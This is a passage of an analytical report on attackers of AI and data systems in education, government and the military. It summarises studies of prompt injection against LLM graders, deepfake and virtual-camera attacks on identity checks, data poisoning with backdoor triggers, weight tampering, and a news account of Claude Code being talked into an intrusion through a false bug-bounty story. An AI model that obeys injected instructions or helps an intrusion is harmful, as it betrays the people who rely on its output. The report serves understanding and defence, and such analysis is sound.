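Lane's messages suggest that he wanted money. The federal prosecutor, Leah Foley, said he had frightened parents "to put a notch in his hacking belt" (WBUR, 2025), which suggests he wanted status. The messages are better evidence, though he may have wanted both. Prosecutors sought at least $160,981 in proceeds from his crimes, while PowerSchool lost more than $14 million, according to CyberScoop. If the first figure is close to what he made, he gained about 1% of what the company lost.

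PowerSchool paid a ransom to have the stolen data deleted, but school districts, including the Toronto and Peel school boards, then received demands of their own. The theft affected about 5.2 million people in Canada, according to FIPA, a Canadian privacy group.

The 2026 attack on Canvas involved disruption as well as the threat of a leak. Canvas, made by Instructure, is a website where schools and universities post reading, set tests and exchange messages. Langreo and Prothero (2026) report in *A Cyberattack on Canvas Could Cause Lasting Aftershocks for Schools* that Instructure discovered the break-in on 29 April. ShinyHunters, a loose group of American and British teenagers and young adults, claimed responsibility. On 7 May, the intruders changed the pages that some users saw after logging in, and some students reportedly found extortion messages. Instructure took Canvas offline while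 many universities were holding final exams.

ShinyHunters claimed to have 275 million records from about 9,000 institutions, according to EdSurge. Canvas has about 30 million active users, so if the claim is true, the total must include former users or several records per person. Instructure said the stolen data included email addresses, course names and messages, but not coursework or passwords.

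On 11 May, Instructure announced a deal with the attacker. Its *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026) says the attacker returned the data, supplied digital evidence of destroying it, and promised not to extort customers. The company did not say what it gave in exchange. Its *Incident Fact Sheet* says "there is never complete certainty" with criminals. Returning the data proves little, because the attacker could have kept a copy.

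Refusing to pay also has consequences, which depend on what the thieves took. In March 2026, Infinite Campus, another supplier of school records software, refused to deal with an extortionist, apparently ShinyHunters. It said the stolen data was mostly staff contact details that schools already publish, according to TechRadar's *11 million students possibly at risk after classroom software hacked* (2026). Los Angeles's school district refused to pay in 2022, and the thieves published 500 gigabytes of files. The files included pupils' psychological assessments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hackers steal personal data of millions of California students in massive breach*.

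That article mainly covers a theft from ETS, which helps run California's school tests. Between May and September 2026, someone used a stolen login to copy the records of millions of current and former pupils, including information about disabilities. Over two days in August, hackers also took data from Frontline Education, whose products include software for school staff records and nurses' notes, through a flaw in another company's software. The total number of people affected is unknown, but one Texas district reported that about 45,000 may have been affected, according to Cybernews' *Hackers breach school tech giant serving 50 million students nationwide* (2026). No ransom demand was publicly known in either case when these reports appeared.

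### Why thieves choose schools and their suppliers

A child's identity can stay useful to a thief for years because children usually have no debts on record and no reason to check their credit. Nhando explains that fraudsters combine real details, such as a Social Security number, with an invented name and address, then apply for credit.

Schools are also poorly defended. Langreo and Prothero cite a 2026 survey in which 65% of school technology leaders said their main obstacles to better security were too few staff and no dedicated budget. EdSurge cites a report in which 82% of school organisations had experienced a security incident, though an incident may not involve theft.

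As in health care, one break-in at a supplier can yield records from many institutions. Nhando reports that PowerSchool did not require a second login check on every account, so a contractor's password was enough to get in.

Attackers can also reach a school supplier's data through software the supplier gets from another company. Mathspace, an Australian company that teaches maths online, lost the details of 1,079,819 people in August 2026 through a flaw in Metabase, a program for exploring company databases. Attackers used the same flaw against at least three other companies that month, according to Help Net Security's *Mathspace breach exposes data on over a million students and parents* (2026).

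Experts and regulators disagree about how much schools are to blame. Doug Levin, who runs a non-profit that helps schools with cybersecurity, told Langreo (2025), in *Close to a ‘Worst-Case Scenario’*, that most PowerSchool customers could have done very little to prevent the theft. Ontario's privacy commissioner found that school boards had lacked reasonable safeguards and said that institutions "cannot outsource their accountability" (CP24, 2025). Both can be right, because a school board cannot watch PowerSchool's network but can put security requirements in the contract and prepare for a breach.

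The PowerSchool, Canvas, ETS and Frontline thefts targeted data platforms, not AI models. No published account of them describes an intruder copying, poisoning or misleading a model.

### What AI adds to the haul

AI gives schools a reason to collect data they never used to keep. Software from the company Gaggle monitors about 6 million American pupils, using AI to scan what they write and search for on school devices and accounts. When it finds signs of self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to a human reviewer, who may alert the school.

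*'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes how reporters asked a school district in Vancouver, Washington, what kind of writing set off these alerts. Officials accidentally gave them links to almost 3,500 unprotected documents, with names included. Pupils had written about suicide, eating disorders and coming out as gay. The documents also contained role-play with AI chatbots and harmless stories that the software had flagged by mistake.

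No one hacked Gaggle in this case, but a thief could have opened the same links. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but leaves the links open until then so that staff who get an alert at night can read it quickly on their phones. Someone who broke into a counsellor's email account could therefore still open the newest alerts, which may concern pupils in immediate danger.

Hackers broke into Navigate360, whose P3 service collects anonymous tips for schools, police and the military. In Reuters' *Hacker Says They Compromised Millions of Confidential Police Tips* (2026), the hacker says they took over a customer's account by deceiving someone, then exploited a software flaw. Navigate360 confirmed in October 2026 that an intruder had copied about 8.3 million tip records between November 2025 and March 2026, according to Cybernews' *Hackers steal 8.3M records from crime tip platform* (2026).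 That number includes police tips and is not a count of pupils.

This theft is a useful warning for AI monitoring, because P3 and AI monitoring systems both gather reports about children in trouble. News coverage of the theft does not describe P3 as an AI product. Straight Arrow News' *Sandy Hook Promise and others use anonymous tips to prevent school shootings* describes a 2003 tip about the sexual abuse of a child. The website DataBreaches.Net used the leaked tip to find the alleged victim's current social media profile. Anonymity also makes the damage harder to repair, and Nevada, whose school tip line Navigate360 manages, says it is the reason it cannot notify affected pupils.

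The hackers' motive seems to have changed, or to have been mixed from the start. Their first statement attacked the police and told people not to help them. They gave the data to journalists and a transparency website, and no one reported a ransom demand. *A Potential Breach of an Anonymous Tip App* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026) quotes Levin calling the attack "classic hacktivism". About a month later, the same group offered to sell the data on a criminal forum for $10,000.

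That is about 0.12 cents a record, compared with about 4 cents a record in the PowerSchool demand. The hackers may have cared little about the price. A company facing lawsuits also has more reason to pay for silence than another criminal has to pay for the data, which would help explain why thieves so often demand money from the victim first.

Tutoring and proctoring software could hold similarly sensitive material. The Mathspace thieves took names and email addresses, but no assessment results. A thief who got into an AI tutor's stored conversations might learn what a pupil struggled with and anything personal the pupil had mentioned. The Bar Examiner notes that remote exams are typically recorded for later review, so a proctoring company may hold video of students in their homes.

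### Pupils who fool automated graders

In 2020, the online learning platform Edgenuity graded 12-year-old Lazare Simmons's first short-answer history homework within seconds and gave him 50 out of 100. His mother, a history professor, compared his answers with the correct ones and guessed that the software was checking for keywords. He began writing two proper sentences followed by a list of possibly relevant words, and got full marks. Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* quotes him telling The Verge that it seemed "an easy way to get a good grade".

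The trick is a simple form of evasion. Edgenuity's website said that some answers would get zero with no keywords and 100% with at least one, so "AI" overstates what the grader does. Teachers could change the marks, but pupils said teachers did not seem to be checking them, according to The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*.

Other pupils pasted the question into the answer box, and one said this had earned full credit "pretty much every time" for a whole term. The evidence comes from only a few pupils, so it is unclear how common the trick was across the more than 20,000 schools that used Edgenuity. Short answers were also only a small part of the work, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*.

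An LLM grader can judge a whole answer, but it is vulnerable to prompt injection. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested five LLMs on 30 questions, with 100 real student answers to each question. They assumed that the student would not know the model, the marking scheme or the questions in advance, so the same added text had to work for any of them.

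They tried three methods. The simplest was an instruction written by a person, such as one telling the grader to ignore the marking scheme. In the second, another LLM wrote the instruction and used the resulting marks to improve it. The third put 32 invented examples of answers with full marks before the student's answer, so that the grader would mark that answer just as generously. On average, the attacks raised the mark 56.9% of the time, counting even small increases.

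The researchers then tried two defences: a warning in the grader's instructions and a separate model that filters out suspicious answers. The table shows how often two of the attacks still raised the mark.

| Grader | Handwritten instruction, with warning | Handwritten instruction, with filter | Invented examples, with warning | Invented examples, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
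| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

The filter worked much better, though the calculation assumes that each answer caught would get the mark it deserved without the added text. The invented examples were the hardest attack to stop, but a teacher who opened the answer would see 32 extra answers in it. A handwritten instruction is shorter and closer to what a pupil might try.

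A smaller test gives a better idea of what a pupil could gain. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), researchers added an instruction to 100 essays by ninth-grade pupils and had GPT-4.1 mark them on a 27-point scale. Marks rose by 6.43 points on average, and every essay gained at least 2. The grader had no protection against injection, so these gains are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a well-designed product. Neither experiment measured how many pupils try this.

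### Getting past proctoring and monitoring

Students who cheat in remote exams often don't need to fool the proctoring software. In *Examining the Examiners* (2021), most of the students surveyed thought cheating was still possible under online proctoring, particularly with a second device. A phone outside the camera's view doesn't appear in the video the software analyzes, so using one is not really an attack on AI.

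Most figures on how often people cheat come from companies that sell exam security. ProctorU found evidence of attempted or actual cheating in more than 6% of proctored exams in 2021, according to eCampus News' *Proctored exams show increased cheating rates* (2022). Caveon's *Secret Shopper Data* (2026) reports that undercover candidates in professional exams completed more than 90% of their scripted cheating and theft tasks without a proctor noticing.

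Combining these figures would not show that more than half of all candidates cheat, because the exams were different and Caveon's candidates were following a script. Caveon's test also included in-person exams, where proctors did just as badly, so it is weak evidence about AI proctoring.

Pupils avoid monitoring software for other reasons. A counsellor in Vancouver said that pupils "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". Some may be hiding threats or bullying, but others want privacy. One girl in Oklahoma stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period, after she learned about the monitoring software Gaggle. She had not attacked the software, but it could no longer monitor those searches, as if she had fooled it.

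### When cheating becomes a crime

The charges against Lane included extortion, entering a computer network without permission and using another person's login. A pupil who adds keywords to an answer to get a better grade does none of these things. They use their own account and type in the box the school provided, so the school can treat it as cheating. Logging in as a teacher to change a mark is an intrusion, even if the pupil's aim is also a better grade.

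Prompt injection is harder to classify as a crime. The pupil has permission to submit an answer, but not to use it to give the grader instructions. If this happened in homework, the school would probably handle it internally by lowering the mark or punishing the pupil. In a professional exam, the consequences can be much worse, even without a criminal charge. The Bar Examiner reports that FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, barred two people from the securities industry for cheating in its online exams.

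## How do fraudsters and intruders attack government AI?

The clearest cases of criminals making money by fooling government AI involve online identity checks. Many agencies that pay benefits or issue tax documents online rely partly on software that examines an identity document and a selfie to confirm who is applying. A fraudster who passes as someone else can claim money or issue documents in that person's name. Governments also face other kinds of attack. TeamPCP's tampered software affected European Commission systems, among others, and some people damage police cameras.

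### How an identity check works

A typical check has three parts. *Document verification* checks an identity card or licence for signs of forgery. *Face matching* compares a new picture of the applicant with the photo on the document, or with one the government already holds. *Liveness detection* tests whether the new picture shows a real person in front of the camera, for instance by asking the applicant to blink or turn their head.

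A face-matching model converts each picture into a long list of numbers. Two pictures of the same person usually produce similar lists, and the software gives the pair a similarity score. It accepts the applicant if the score is above a threshold set by the agency or its supplier. Liveness detection often works similarly, by scoring how likely the picture is to be genuine.

No threshold classifies every applicant correctly, because a genuine applicant with a ten-year-old photo may score low and an impostor who looks like the victim may score high. Raising the threshold stops more impostors but also turns away more genuine applicants.

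In an invented example, 100,000 people apply for a benefit, and 1,000 of them are impostors who use stolen documents but show their own faces to the camera.

| Threshold | Genuine applicants refused | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 495 (0.5%) | 100 (10%) |
| 0.7 | 1,980 (2%) | 30 (3%) |
| 0.8 | 5,940 (6%) | 10 (1%) |

If each accepted impostor costs the agency $10,000, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 saves $700,000 and wrongly refuses another 1,485 people, a saving of about $470 per wrongful refusal. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 saves another $200,000 and wrongly refuses another 3,960 people, or about $50 per wrongful refusal. If a clerk's check of each refused applicant costs $100, only the first increase is worthwhile. This calculation leaves out the harm to the applicants, some of whom may need the money for rent.

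### The Shanghai tax fraud

In the Shanghai case, a government tax platform used face recognition to check whether users were who they claimed to be. A user who passed could issue official invoices through a company. A business that buys a false invoice can use it to claim an expense it never had, and so pay less tax.

The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that the fraudsters bought personal details and sharp photographs on an online black market. They used an app to turn each photograph into a video in which the face nodded, blinked and opened its mouth, the kinds of movement a liveness check requires. One suspect said a special phone, with its camera off, then sent the video to the system. MITRE ATLAS adds that the phones were cheap models running modified versions of Android and a *virtual camera*, a program that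 presents a stored video as live footage.

The face matching may have worked perfectly, because the video showed the victim's own face. The system failed by treating the pictures as if they came from the phone's camera.

Accounts of the payoff differ. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023) says the pair collected $77 million, and MITRE (2023) calls the same sum "losses". But the South China Morning Post, citing a Chinese newspaper's report on the prosecutors' case, gives 500 million yuan ($76.2 million) as the value of the false invoices. Sellers of false invoices would normally receive only a small part of the face value. If the pair had charged 2%, a rate made up for illustration, they would have earned about $1.5 million. The government's loss would depend on how much tax the buyers avoided.

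The face recognition system apparently never caught them. TechNadu, a technology news site, reports that they were discovered because they tried to issue several false invoices for the same company, which set off other checks in the tax system. Prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district later described what is probably the same case, without giving names or sums. *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (袁, 2021) reports that investigators found the face fraud through a very large false-invoice case, and that the culprits were convicted of infringing citizens' personal information. The culprits had also helped other people get past face checks in government, security, payment and shopping apps.

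That kind of help cost 25 to 300 yuan ($3.80 to $46), depending on the difficulty and risk, according to TechNadu. A gang that police in Hefei broke up in April 2021 charged only 2 to 10 yuan for each fake video, according to 新华视点's *多地现“变脸”诈骗案* (2022), an investigation by China's state news agency. So *c* in the payoff formula was tiny for anyone who could buy the service and had a profitable use for a false identity.

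### The California unemployment fraud

California's Employment Development Department paid a private company, ID.me, to check that people claiming unemployment benefits were who they said they were. Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey filed at least 180 false claims between October 2020 and December 2021, according to *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California. He used names, birth dates and Social Security numbers from the dark web.

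His method was much simpler than the one in Shanghai. MITRE ATLAS reports that he photographed himself in wigs, obtained fake driving licences that combined those photographs with his victims' details, and uploaded each licence with a selfie. Both the licence and the selfie showed his face, so the face matching was correct. The mistake was accepting a forged licence. The wigs probably helped him look like a different person in each claim.

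Jaklitsch sought more than $7.5 million, and the state and federal governments lost at least $3.4 million. According to MITRE ATLAS, he received that $3.4 million. The gap between what the governments lost and what he took is probably smaller than in the Shanghai case, because the benefits were paid onto debit cards that he used at cash machines.

ID.me identified him through its own investigation and told federal investigators. Frank on Fraud, a blog, says the company noticed that he kept appearing in cheap wigs and a beard. It also gives an early count of 78 claims, of which at least 68 had succeeded and paid $900,000, or about $13,000 each. The blog says the investigation began in December 2020, and court documents say the fraud ended a year later. If both dates are right, he continued for about a year after the investigation began. His sentence of six years and nine months also covers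 a separate fraud involving pandemic loans to businesses.

A higher face-matching threshold would have done little to stop him. Suppose another 200 fraudsters join the invented example, all with forged licences showing their own faces. They score as well as genuine applicants, so 199 of them pass at a threshold of 0.6 and 188 still pass at 0.8. Raising the threshold therefore stops 11 more fraudsters but wrongly refuses 5,445 more honest people. A video made from the victim's photograph could pass the face matching just as easily.

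Comparing each new selfie with all the earlier ones might have exposed Jaklitsch sooner. But the agency or its supplier would have to keep a searchable database of applicants' faces. With millions of applicants, some strangers' faces would also match by chance, and a clerk would have to check those matches.

### Deepfakes and injected video

Attackers can give a face check a false picture in two ways. In a *presentation attack*, the attacker shows the camera something fake, such as a mask or a video on another screen. In an *injection attack*, the attacker uses software to replace the camera's picture before it reaches the check, as in Shanghai. Attackers can use a *deepfake*, a realistic fake picture or video made with AI, in either type of attack.

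A presentation attack can be very crude. Local government employees in Wenzhou, China, clocked in absent colleagues by wearing printed masks of their faces to fool an attendance system, according to the OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025). They wanted pay or credit for work nobody had done. Surveillance cameras recorded them using the masks.

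A supplier may have tested its product against only one of the two kinds of attack. Haider explains in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* that one international standard covers presentation attacks, while a European one, published in late 2024, covers injection. A product that passes the first test may still fail the second. Haider, who works for an identity-checking company, adds that a phone app can usually inspect the device for a virtual camera more thoroughly than a web page can. So an agency that lets people apply through a browser, perhaps because some of them cannot install an app, may be easier to fool.

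Recent cases show that criminals use these methods, although most of the known targets are outside government. In August 2026, police in Murcia, Spain, arrested a man who had allegedly tried 38 times to obtain digital signatures in the names of more than 30 real people. Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* describes how he joined video calls with a company that issues electronic certificates. He used software to change his face to match a forged identity card, and coloured household bulbs to imitate the shine of the card's holograms. The software lagged, and the company's security staff saw his real face for about a second.

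The Murcia case is only partly an attack on AI, because the fraudster also had to deceive people watching the call. Police have not said how many attempts succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026). The signatures were meant for later fraud, so even a successful attempt would not have paid him immediately.

Police in Qingdao, China, broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 fake face videos to get past face recognition, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026). At the Hefei gang's prices, the videos would have sold for 100,000 to 500,000 yuan in total, though prices may have changed since 2021.

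In Nanjing, a man bought personal data on 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to enter 23 accounts on a financial platform. He stole 15,996 yuan (about $2,200) and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, according to the OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025). He took less than $100 per account on average, compared with about $13,000 for each successful claim in the early count of Jaklitsch's fraud. Two cases are too few to establish an average for either kind of fraud, but a thief who enters an existing account can take only the money available there, while a false benefit claim can create a new payment.

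Figures for the overall trend are weaker evidence. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) reports that Entrust, which sells identity checks, detected 165% more deepfakes than the year before. Better detection or more customers would also raise that number, and it excludes deepfakes that Entrust missed. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* cites an Interpol report in which AI played a part in 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa in 2025. That figure covers all kinds of cybercrime that used AI, so it does not measure attacks on identity checks.

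The US Department of Homeland Security tested how well seven suppliers' products could validate identity documents, the part of the check that Jaklitsch got past. The results ranged from "qualified success to abysmal failure", according to Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts*. The suppliers had been chosen as among the best available, so an agency that bought an average product might do worse. In September 2026, the department extended its tests to deepfakes and AI-generated documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*).

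An agency can also reduce the payoff from a false identity. Haider suggests low limits on new accounts and an extra check before the first large withdrawal. A benefits office could make a small first payment and check the claimant's employment before sending the rest. The employment check would have helped against Jaklitsch even if the forged licences had been perfect, because many of his supposed claimants still had jobs.

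### Chatbots and agents that read citizens' documents

Governments can also use LLMs to answer questions from the public or to read documents people submit. Both uses are vulnerable to prompt injection, though someone who manipulates a public chatbot may gain only an embarrassing screenshot or free use of an LLM the agency pays for.

The risk is greater if the chatbot can run code or access secret keys. MITRE ATLAS describes a test of MathGPT, a website that used an LLM to write and run code for maths problems. The tester got it to reveal the site's API key, then used another prompt to make the site hang until its server restarted. If a benefits chatbot had the same flaws, an attacker could run up a large bill for the agency or cut citizens off from the service.

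An AI agent that reads submissions is a more valuable target because its output may affect a decision about money. Suppose a city uses one to rank bids for a contract that would bring the winner $200,000 in profit. A bidder could hide a sentence in its proposal telling the agent to describe the bid as the strongest. If this raises the bidder's chance of winning by five percentage points, the trick is worth $10,000 on average and costs almost nothing to try. A campaign group could use the same method to make its view look more popular in an AI summary of comments on a planned road.

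An outsider might also redirect a payment that has already been approved. In another test that MITRE ATLAS describes, researchers from the security company Zenity planted text in material that Microsoft's Copilot assistant searched. A user who asked for payment details could then receive the attacker's bank account number. In a government payments office, this could divert a supplier's money without the attacker passing an identity check.

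It is uncertain whether any criminal has yet profited from prompt injection against a public service. The MathGPT and Copilot cases were tests of commercial products. A successful attack could also be mistaken for an ordinary error, as an altered dose or scan could be in a hospital.

Hiding instructions in a proposal is risky for a bidder because it leaves evidence in a document with the bidder's name on it, which the agency may keep for years. In the payoff formula, *q* is therefore higher for an applicant than for an anonymous key thief, unless the applicant is using a stolen identity. The agency can also keep the LLM out of the final decision. If ordinary software calculates a benefit from payroll records, a planted sentence might spoil the LLM's summary of the claim but could not increase the payment.

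### AI as the intruder's tool in Mexico

The intruder who breached nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 used AI as a tool. The company Gambit Security found that the intruder used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, and that Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands sent to government computers, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* names the federal tax authority and the National Electoral Institute among the victims, and reports that the intruder exploited at least 20 security flaws. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* puts the theft at hundreds of millions of citizen records, which is more than Mexico's population, so many people must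 appear more than once. SC Media describes a single hacker, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group. Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. The intruder had pretended to be part of a bug bounty programme, which pays people to find security flaws. This deception manipulated Anthropic's AI system, but the published accounts do not describe an attack on any AI that the Mexican agencies used.

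## Who attacks military AI, and why?

The usual attacker of military AI is an enemy state, because few others gain much when it fails. Armed forces use AI to identify targets in images, guide drones and missiles, analyse intelligence and plan supplies. If a missile's software overlooks a parked bomber, the state that owns the bomber keeps it, but a criminal gets nothing to sell. Criminals have more reason to attack the companies that build these systems, whose files they can sell or hold to ransom.

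### Why states are the main attackers

In the payoff formula, *V* is very large for a country at war, but *c* is also high. To alter a targeting model, an attacker must first find out which model the enemy uses, then reach a network that may have no connection to the internet. A spy agency can spend years on this, and its officers risk little if they stay in their own country.

Attackers may also be able to gain more from a single intrusion than before. The Pentagon's AI chief says that Maven, the department's AI platform for analysing data, has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Anyone who broke into Maven could learn things that used to be spread across several programs.

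According to Google's *How we’re helping democracies stay ahead of digital threats*, state-backed hackers are particularly interested in drone makers, and China runs more campaigns against the defence sector than any other country. In Help Net Security's *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption*, Google analyst Luke McNamara says attackers often want a defence company's research, or access they can use later. These findings cover the whole defence industry, so AI may be only a small part of what the hackers take.

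### Where states and criminals overlap

North Korea steals both secrets and money, which makes its hackers hard to classify. The US Justice Department announced in June 2025 that overseas IT workers had obtained remote jobs at American companies with help from people in the United States. The helpers set up shell companies and bank accounts to receive the workers' pay, and at least six of them shared about $700,000. Between January and April 2024, someone in the scheme accessed files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The department later said, when it announced the sentences of two helpers, that the files included technical data protected by arms-export rules.

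The scheme was a crime for profit, an insider attack and possibly espionage. The wages would have been reason enough for it, so the contractor's AI work may have been an extra benefit rather than the target.

An extortionist who fails to get a ransom for a drone maker's training images could offer them to an enemy government. States also hire criminals so that they can deny involvement, according to Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a study from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS). Hershkovitz expects that an insider with a grudge would cause obvious damage, while one recruited by a foreign state would leave a subtle, lasting flaw.

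Some attackers oppose a war or the companies that supply it. Hacktivists and Russian state-linked hackers have targeted contractors whose drones are used in Ukraine, according to Google research reposted by ThreatBeat. Opponents have also used violence, as in the 1970 bombing of a US army research centre.

### What the law allows in war

The law of war generally lets soldiers deceive the enemy with camouflage, decoys and false information, whether the deception works on a person or on software. An army may, for example, paint a truck to confuse a drone's image recognition. But soldiers may not pretend to have legal protection in order to kill or capture someone, and an army may not put a red cross on an ammunition truck so that a drone classifies it as an ambulance.

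Soldiers who follow these rules cannot normally be prosecuted for fighting, but civilians can. A civilian who jams a military drone during a peacetime exercise, perhaps as a protest, may be committing a crime even if a soldier could lawfully do the same in battle.

International law does not clearly forbid spying, but countries punish the spies they catch, which is why American prosecutors could treat the IT-worker scheme as ordinary fraud. Whether a computer attack is an act of war depends mainly on how much harm it does. Copying a contractor's training data would almost certainly not qualify, but altering software so that a weapon fired on its own side might.

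### How strong the evidence is for each route

In the table, "documented" means that someone has used the method in a real conflict or crime, "demonstrated" means that researchers have made it work, and "feared" means that experts have only warned about it.

| Route | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Decoys and altered appearance | Documented, though it is uncertain how often they fool AI |
| Jammed or false signals | Documented against drones and missiles; feared against the servers that run military AI |
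| Poisoned open data | Demonstrated on civilian models; feared for military ones |
| Compromised suppliers | Documented for stealing data; demonstrated for changing a model's answers |

### Tyres on Russian bombers

Armies were fooling photo analysts long before image-recognition software existed. Before D-Day, the Allies placed inflatable tanks in England, and German analysts took them for an army preparing to invade near Calais (Comiter, 2019). In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, Comiter argues that image-recognition software has the same weakness because it also matches patterns.

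In autumn 2023, Russia put car tyres on the wings and bodies of bombers at Engels air base, about 300 miles from Ukraine. Ukraine had recently received or built missiles that find their targets with an infrared camera and a stored library of images. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* describes the tyres as an attempt to stop the missiles from matching the bombers to those images. Russia also painted the outlines of bombers on the ground, probably to draw missiles away from the real ones.

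The main official comment came from Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, who said in September 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Moore's quoted words describe only the effect on software, though The War Zone treats them as confirmation of Russia's purpose. The Defense Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* (2024) is more careful, calling that purpose "likely". Russia has never explained the tyres, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*, and some observers thought they were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones.

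The most plausible explanation is still that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles, but that would not necessarily make them an attack on AI. A missile can compare a picture with stored images without using a model trained on data, and it is unclear how closely the software in Ukraine's missiles resembles the models Moore had in mind.

It is also unclear whether the tyres work. They did not stop Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web in 2025, in which drones launched from inside Russia destroyed several bombers. But pilots steered those drones remotely for at least part of the flight, and a person can easily recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

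Russia's continued use of tyres is weak evidence that they work, because they cost so little. Suppose, for illustration, that covering a $100 million bomber with tyres costs $2,000. The tyres would be worth the money if they saved one bomber in 50,000, so even a commander who seriously doubted the idea might try it.

Moore was more concerned about how long an army would take to respond. If it takes six months to retrain its model to recognise planes with tyres on their wings, the enemy can put something else there the next day. Moore wanted soldiers in the field to be able to label new pictures and retrain the model on them. That would shorten the delay but also give more people access to the training data, including any insider who wanted to corrupt it.

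### Jammed and false signals

Both sides in Ukraine jam drones by drowning out their radio links or satellite navigation signals with noise. They also send false navigation signals that make a drone miscalculate its position. These attacks usually target a radio or navigation receiver rather than an AI model, although a model that relies on the drone's position will also make errors.

Jamming has also given armies a reason to use more AI. As The War Zone points out, radio jamming has no effect on a missile that recognises its target with a camera. The defender has to change what the camera picks up instead, for instance with paint, decoys or tyres.

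False signals could also disrupt the computers that run military AI. In Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), Captain Scott Pleasants of the US Army Reserve describes how an intruder could make overheated servers report that they are nearly idle, so that the software assigning work sends them more. Pleasants bases the warning on Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid. In 2022, hackers used the grid's own control software to trip circuit breakers during a missile strike. The comparison is reasonable, but Pleasants gives no example of such an attack on military AI.

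### The INSS study of data poisoning

Hershkovitz argues that data poisoning suits states because they can do it without entering a secret network. Defence agencies often adapt publicly available models, so an enemy who tampers with a public model or dataset might influence a classified system built from it. Peacetime tests would miss a backdoor whose trigger appears only in war, such as a pattern painted on enemy vehicles. If the target were a model that forecasts the need for spare parts, the army might blame its gradual decline on ordinary wear.

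This is a good account of why a state might want to poison military AI, but the evidence that any state has done so is thin. Hershkovitz calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presents four real-world cases:

| Case | Who did it | Was the target military? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay, 2016 | Members of the public | No |
| Wikipedia and web datasets, 2023 | Researchers showing that an attack was practical | No |
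| A model that calculates doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, 2018 | Researchers running an experiment | No |
| The Pravda network | A Russian-linked group of more than 180 fake news websites | No |

The Pravda network is the only case that suggests poisoning by a state. Investigators found more than 1,900 links to its websites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, mostly in articles about the war in Ukraine. Hershkovitz concludes that the network has successfully poisoned the training data of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which gave no warning when asked about related material. The links are good evidence of an attempt to spread propaganda, but weaker evidence that the propaganda changed any model, since a chatbot can also repeat a false story it just found on the web.

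Other parts of the study have similar problems. Hershkovitz writes that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to companies aligned with states, but cites experiments, surveys and a law article, one of them from 2017. Hershkovitz also gives NotPetya as an example of states and criminals working together, but that Russian attack used destructive software, not poisoned data. To show how a trigger might activate hidden poisoning, Hershkovitz uses an experiment with stickers on a stop sign. Comiter cites the same experiment as a case of what this report calls evasion, which requires no poisoning.

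Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry supported the research, so it may reflect what officials fear more than what enemies have done. But poisoning is so hard to detect that the lack of a known military case is not strong evidence that none exists.

### Changing a model's answers through its hardware

An attacker who can reach the servers can tamper with a model without poisoning any data. In October 2026, the hardware-security company Eclypsium showed that it could change a model's internal numbers, or *weights*, while they were in a server's memory. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user would not have noticed anything.

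The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach a *data processing unit* or a *baseboard management controller*. A data processing unit helps to run a data centre and can read and change a server's memory. A baseboard management controller is a small computer that lets staff manage a server remotely, even when the server is off. Some of the server's security settings must also be disabled.

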